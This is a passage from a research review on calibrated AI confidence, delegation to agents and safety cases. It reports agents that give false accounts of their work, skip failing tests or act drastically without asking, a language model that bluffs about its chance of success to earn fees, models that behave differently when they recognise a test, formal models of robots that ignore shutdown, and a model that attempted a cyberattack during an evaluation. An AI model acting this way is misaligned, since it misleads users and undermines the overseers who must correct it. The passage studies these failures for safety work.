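In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how often people could find the missing panel in a series of visual patterns with help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Twenty participants saw the AI's probability for every option as well as its answer. They solved 60.5% of the puzzles, not significantly more than participants who saw only the answer.

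Cohen and colleagues then applied a fixed rule to the responses of the same twenty people. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability exceeded the second by a set margin, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy to 69.5%. They applied the rule after the fact, so this figure may overstate its benefit, but the result suggests that the probabilities held information that people did not use. It also gives some support to rules, like the one proposed in ARCHES, that act on low confidence without waiting for a person.

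Showing people probabilities again did not improve their accuracy on verbal questions from a law-school admission test. People who saw the probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. Explanations written by a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, so people may need the reasoning more than the probability for some tasks.

People sometimes resist a confident system. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the detector was that an account was a lie, the further people departed from its rating. When the detector was right 89% of the time, people using it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. They did worse because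 they overruled a detector that was usually right, not because they ignored its confidence levels, which Loconte and colleagues had assigned at random. Reluctance to call someone a liar may explain part of this, which would make the result less applicable to other kinds of work.

Experts who wanted to win did much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 trivia matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents chosen from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the humans on a team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They rarely switched from a correct answer to an agent's wrong one (1.7% of opportunities) or failed to adopt an agent's correct answer when their own was wrong (3.9%).

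They achieved this almost entirely without the confidence scores. When teams revised an answer, they relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8% of cases and on confidence in only 2.2%. The few choices based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time, so teams had good reason to ignore it. The agents had different designs, and their confidence scores were not comparable. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

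Another part of the game was closer to delegation, because agents could answer without a human check unless their team muted them. Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams. But teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time, and 73% of the time they acted too late, when the agent might already have lost them points. Teams could identify the best moment only in hindsight, so none could have chosen it every time.

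### What one number leaves out

People can be unhappy that they delegated a task even when it succeeds. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result as successful. When the agent emailed a professor, their trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) and their wish to approve its actions beforehand was highest (4.65). A report giving the email a 95% chance of being good would not have resolved their objection, because they wanted to check the agent's actions first.

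Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied this kind of failure on a larger scale. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of agents that had not done the work as the user expected. They left out simple failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem, so their taxonomy covers many failures that a probability of success may not reveal. It has 23 categories in seven groups. The last column below lists what a report would have to include to warn of each group.

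| Kind of failure | Share | Example | What a report would have to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0% | Running on without progress | Chance of finishing within a given time and budget |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved | The planned steps and the chance of keeping to them |
| False accounts of the work | 17.3% | Reporting a change that the agent never made | What the agent did, with evidence the user can check |
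| Misjudged authority | 15.7% | Taking a drastic step without asking | Steps that the user can't undo, and when the agent will ask |
| Poor conduct towards the user | 6.8% | Sounding surer than the evidence allows | Confidence in individual claims |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names | What data the agent will use and who could see it |
| Gamed checks | 1.9% | Skipping tests that fail | Which checks the agent ran, skipped or changed |

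Overconfidence makes up only 3.6% of the descriptions, but the shares reflect what people post about and are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had encountered most often differed from those most common on Reddit. Of the 17 asked about overconfidence, 13 had experienced it.

The users also expected more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). This is also a problem for calibration, because a failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. Confidence reports that matched such a record would be too high, and the missing failures could be the most serious ones.

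The delegation rule can include this kind of harm. Let q be the chance that the agent does something the user would not have allowed, and d the damage if it does. The threshold for delegating then becomes 1 − (e − c − qd)/r. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of damage worth 40 raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. Delegating even the sorting reporter's best tasks, which have a 90% chance of success, would then be no better than doing them oneself, and the report would not show this.

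A fuller report would therefore give separate probabilities for things the user can check afterwards, such as whether the agent stays within its budget or changes only the files the user named. Researchers could test these for calibration in the same way as a probability of success. Mittal and colleagues also recommend a preview before the work starts, a view of the agent's actions arranged by goal while it runs, and evidence such as screenshots at the end, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. If an action can't be undone, blocking it until the user approves is safer than relying on any forecast. An agent with a 99% chance of asking before it sends an email will still send about one in a hundred without permission.

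## When the system gains by misreporting or reports on its own alignment

Better training and feedback can correct reports that are wrong by mistake, but they may fail with a system that gains from misreporting. Critch and Krueger worry that Direction 2 could do harm for this reason, because its methods might speed up AI development but fail on systems close to prepotence. This could happen if calibrated safety reports are fundamentally harder to get from a system that can plan how to deceive its assessors. Developers who had learned to rely on the reports while building weaker systems would then lack calibrated ones when they most needed them.

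Critch and Krueger suggest that other transparency tools might detect such planning, but they worry that these tools may not work on near-prepotent systems either. The nearest current practice is to have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

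### An agent that earns a fee for every delegated task

An ordinary usage fee can be enough to make misreporting worthwhile. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti analyse an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds.

The game has two rounds with one task in each. A finished task is worth 1 to the user, doing it herself costs 0.5 and the agent's fee is 0.1, so under the delegation rule she should delegate if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent has an 85% chance of succeeding on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. It always knows which kind it faces, and it reports either 85% or 15%. Some agents are honest, while strategic agents report whatever will earn them the most. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy, and she sees the outcome only if she delegates.

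Suppose she believes that every report is honest. Honest agents that report 85% still fail 15% of the time, so she attributes a failure to bad luck and learns nothing about the agent from it. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report 85%, collect the fee and fail without hurting its reputation. Because the agent gains by bluffing whenever she believes it, honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour).

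Even in a single round, bluffing can take away most of what she gains by delegating. Suppose half of all agents are honest, half of all tasks are easy, and strategic agents always report 85%. Of 100 tasks, 75 come with a report of 85%. Fifty of these are easy and 25 are hard, so about 62% succeed. She should still delegate them, but she ends up only 1.25 better off than if she had done all 100 tasks herself, compared with 12.5 if every agent had reported honestly.

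Users can't solve this by learning to discount the reports. They could learn to interpret the inflated reports in the earlier example because good and bad tasks got different numbers, but a strategic agent gives both the same number.

Concern for later fees restrains the agent only partly. If the user's trust would survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, an agent that cares enough about the second round bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop completely, because the user would then blame any failure on bad luck and keep trusting it, so bluffing wouldn't put later fees at risk.

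### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. They gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so its false reports could not come from misjudging its ability. Over about 4,000 decisions, the model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones.

This is weaker evidence about how models behave on their own, because the model was instructed to maximise its fees and told that it was "strategic" and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when it is pursuing payment, but not that models pursue payment unprompted. The share of hard tasks with a false report also depended on the wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt.

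The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In situations where the only equilibrium is to bluff every time, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. It underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure, so a model that understood its user better might bluff more.

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once as part of the game.

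| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.9 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The reports also became worse at distinguishing tasks the system got right from tasks it got wrong, which is clearer evidence of misreporting. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, so a user could not use them to rank those tasks.

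They also calculated that, given the agent's behaviour in the first experiment, a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, she could not recover 71% of that loss, or about half of the possible gains, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The user was a formula for updating beliefs perfectly, and the game lasted two rounds. Arghal and colleagues measured the model's behaviour only in the first round and assumed that it would always bluff in the second, which accounts for two thirds of the trusting user's loss. They tested one model. A provider that charges a flat subscription would also have less reason to encourage bluffing than one that charges for each task. The argument against honest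 reporting depends less on these details and applies when an agent gains from use and the user can't tell a bluff from bad luck.

### Paying for accurate reports

Scoring the agent by outcomes with a proper scoring rule, which makes the true probability the best report, restores honesty only if the score outweighs what the agent gains from the user's decision. Suppose the agent keeps its fee of 0.1 and also pays a penalty equal to the squared error of its report on every task. If its true chance of success is 50% and it reports 60%, its expected penalty rises by only 0.01, and it may earn the fee by doing so. It would exaggerate whenever its true chance was between about 28% and 60%. Multiplying the penalty by ten would only narrow that range to between 50% and 60%.

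Changing the payment works better. Suppose the fee only covers the cost of running the agent, and the agent also earns a bonus of 0.04 for each success and pays 0.06 for each failure. It then profits on average only from tasks where its chance of success is above 60%. The user should delegate those same tasks, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate its chance of success.

For this to work, the user must control what the agent earns, which she doesn't in the Confidence Game. She also has to notice failures, since an agent that hides them would still collect the bonus, and she has to learn the outcome while a penalty can still matter. A developer can meet these conditions when training a model on questions with known answers, but they are much harder to meet when the question is whether the system is safe to deploy.

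### A probability that a system is aligned

The most ambitious use Critch and Krueger propose is judging before deployment whether a powerful system is aligned or prepotent. Anyone who makes this judgment lacks a track record, as Charlie did, and would need a long one. About 300 systems judged "99% aligned" would have to be deployed without a failure to show with 95% confidence that such judgments are not overstated.

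The outcome would also come too late if a prepotent system turned out to be misaligned in ARCHES's sense, because nobody would be left to correct the method. If developers reject a system, they never learn whether it would have been safe, just as the user in the Confidence Game learns nothing about tasks she keeps.

There is also no agreed test of alignment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much safety work is enough.

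Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and recent incidents show that they sometimes don't. Tests are also harder to interpret when models recognise them. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, so what matters is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

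cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures on this. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect, so a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result. When Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests, UK AISI likewise could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation.

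### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident one can be in such an argument. They used a small fragment of a case that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, one has to be 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Being 95% confident in each part would give only about 70% confidence in the fragment. Barrett and colleagues expect the required levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about future events, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

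They estimated probabilities for the parts using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. They replaced the experts with language models so that other people could repeat the process. But repeating it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and models that are overconfident about their own work may also be overconfident about a safety argument.

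Several separate arguments for the same claim can support more confidence than a single argument in which every step must hold. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has roughly this structure. It rates unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models as "very unlikely" on four grounds, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Two of these grounds, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones, could be wrong for the same reason if models behave well when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists underestimated evaluation awareness among the limitations. Claude, the system under assessment, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

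Outsiders can check the reasoning even without a record of past verdicts, as Alice did when she looked into Charlie's market research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not test the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

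Assessors could build a record by making smaller safety predictions that they can soon check. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster, which depends on how often her earlier forecasts were right. A safety assessor could give the probability that an outside team will break a safeguard within a week, or that an agent will exceed its permissions in the next thousand tasks. After a few hundred predictions, Charlie would have a record, as Bob does, and anyone could check the assessor's calibration.

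A good record on small predictions would still be limited evidence that an assessor's verdict on alignment is reliable. Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar questions, as it did for the models that Damani and colleagues trained. The small predictions would also mostly concern systems that can't deceive their assessors, or failures that people can detect. A bad record would be more informative, because an assessor who is overconfident about next week's tests gives people no reason to trust the verdict. The approach may work better for prepotence than for alignment, since developers can test some of the relevant abilities separately, such as self-replication or independent research. But a system could hide its abilities in these tests too.

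### Caution when confidence is low

The theory behind the rule that a system should stop or act cautiously at low confidence comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that is unsure how much a person would value its planned action. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If U is the value of the action to the person and she always decides correctly, the robot expects:

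- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose U has a 60% chance of being 10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6 because the person stops the action when U is −10.

This advantage depends on calibration. If the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, it expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, so it will act without permission if the delay lowers the payoff by 0.2. If its true chance of being right is 60%, it gets 2 on average from acting, when it would have got 5.8 from waiting.

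*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the robot may even ignore a direct instruction to shut down. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores the shutdown instruction for the same reason. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the most anyone can gain from the game is 2.

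The faulty robot is uncertain only between two possibilities that both favour the risky action, so a rule that triggers caution at low confidence would never trigger. Critch and Krueger cite Carey for the case in which a system has a wrong prior (wrong initial probabilities). Carey's worked examples use the sign error instead, but Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problems with trivial changes.

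The outcome improves if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, a strategy that earns 0.9 on average. But the large losses return if a faulty robot can bypass the point where the instruction takes effect. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because robots without the fault then shut down too. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified part of the program working correctly rather than on the whole system having the right beliefs.

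*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game where neither side sees everything. The proof defines a working off switch as one that leaves the agent off if the agent waits and the human then says "off". Carey's objection still applies to any real system built this way, since its developers could program the utilities incorrectly.

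A system may also fail to act on its own report. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a UK AISI test. In simulated repetitions, the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, by contrast, models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated confidence. A rule that relies on a model to stop itself would have failed in the simulated attacks, even though the model gave a correct warning when asked. Separate software or a person would have to enforce the stop, and as in Carey's example, this works only if the model can't get around it.
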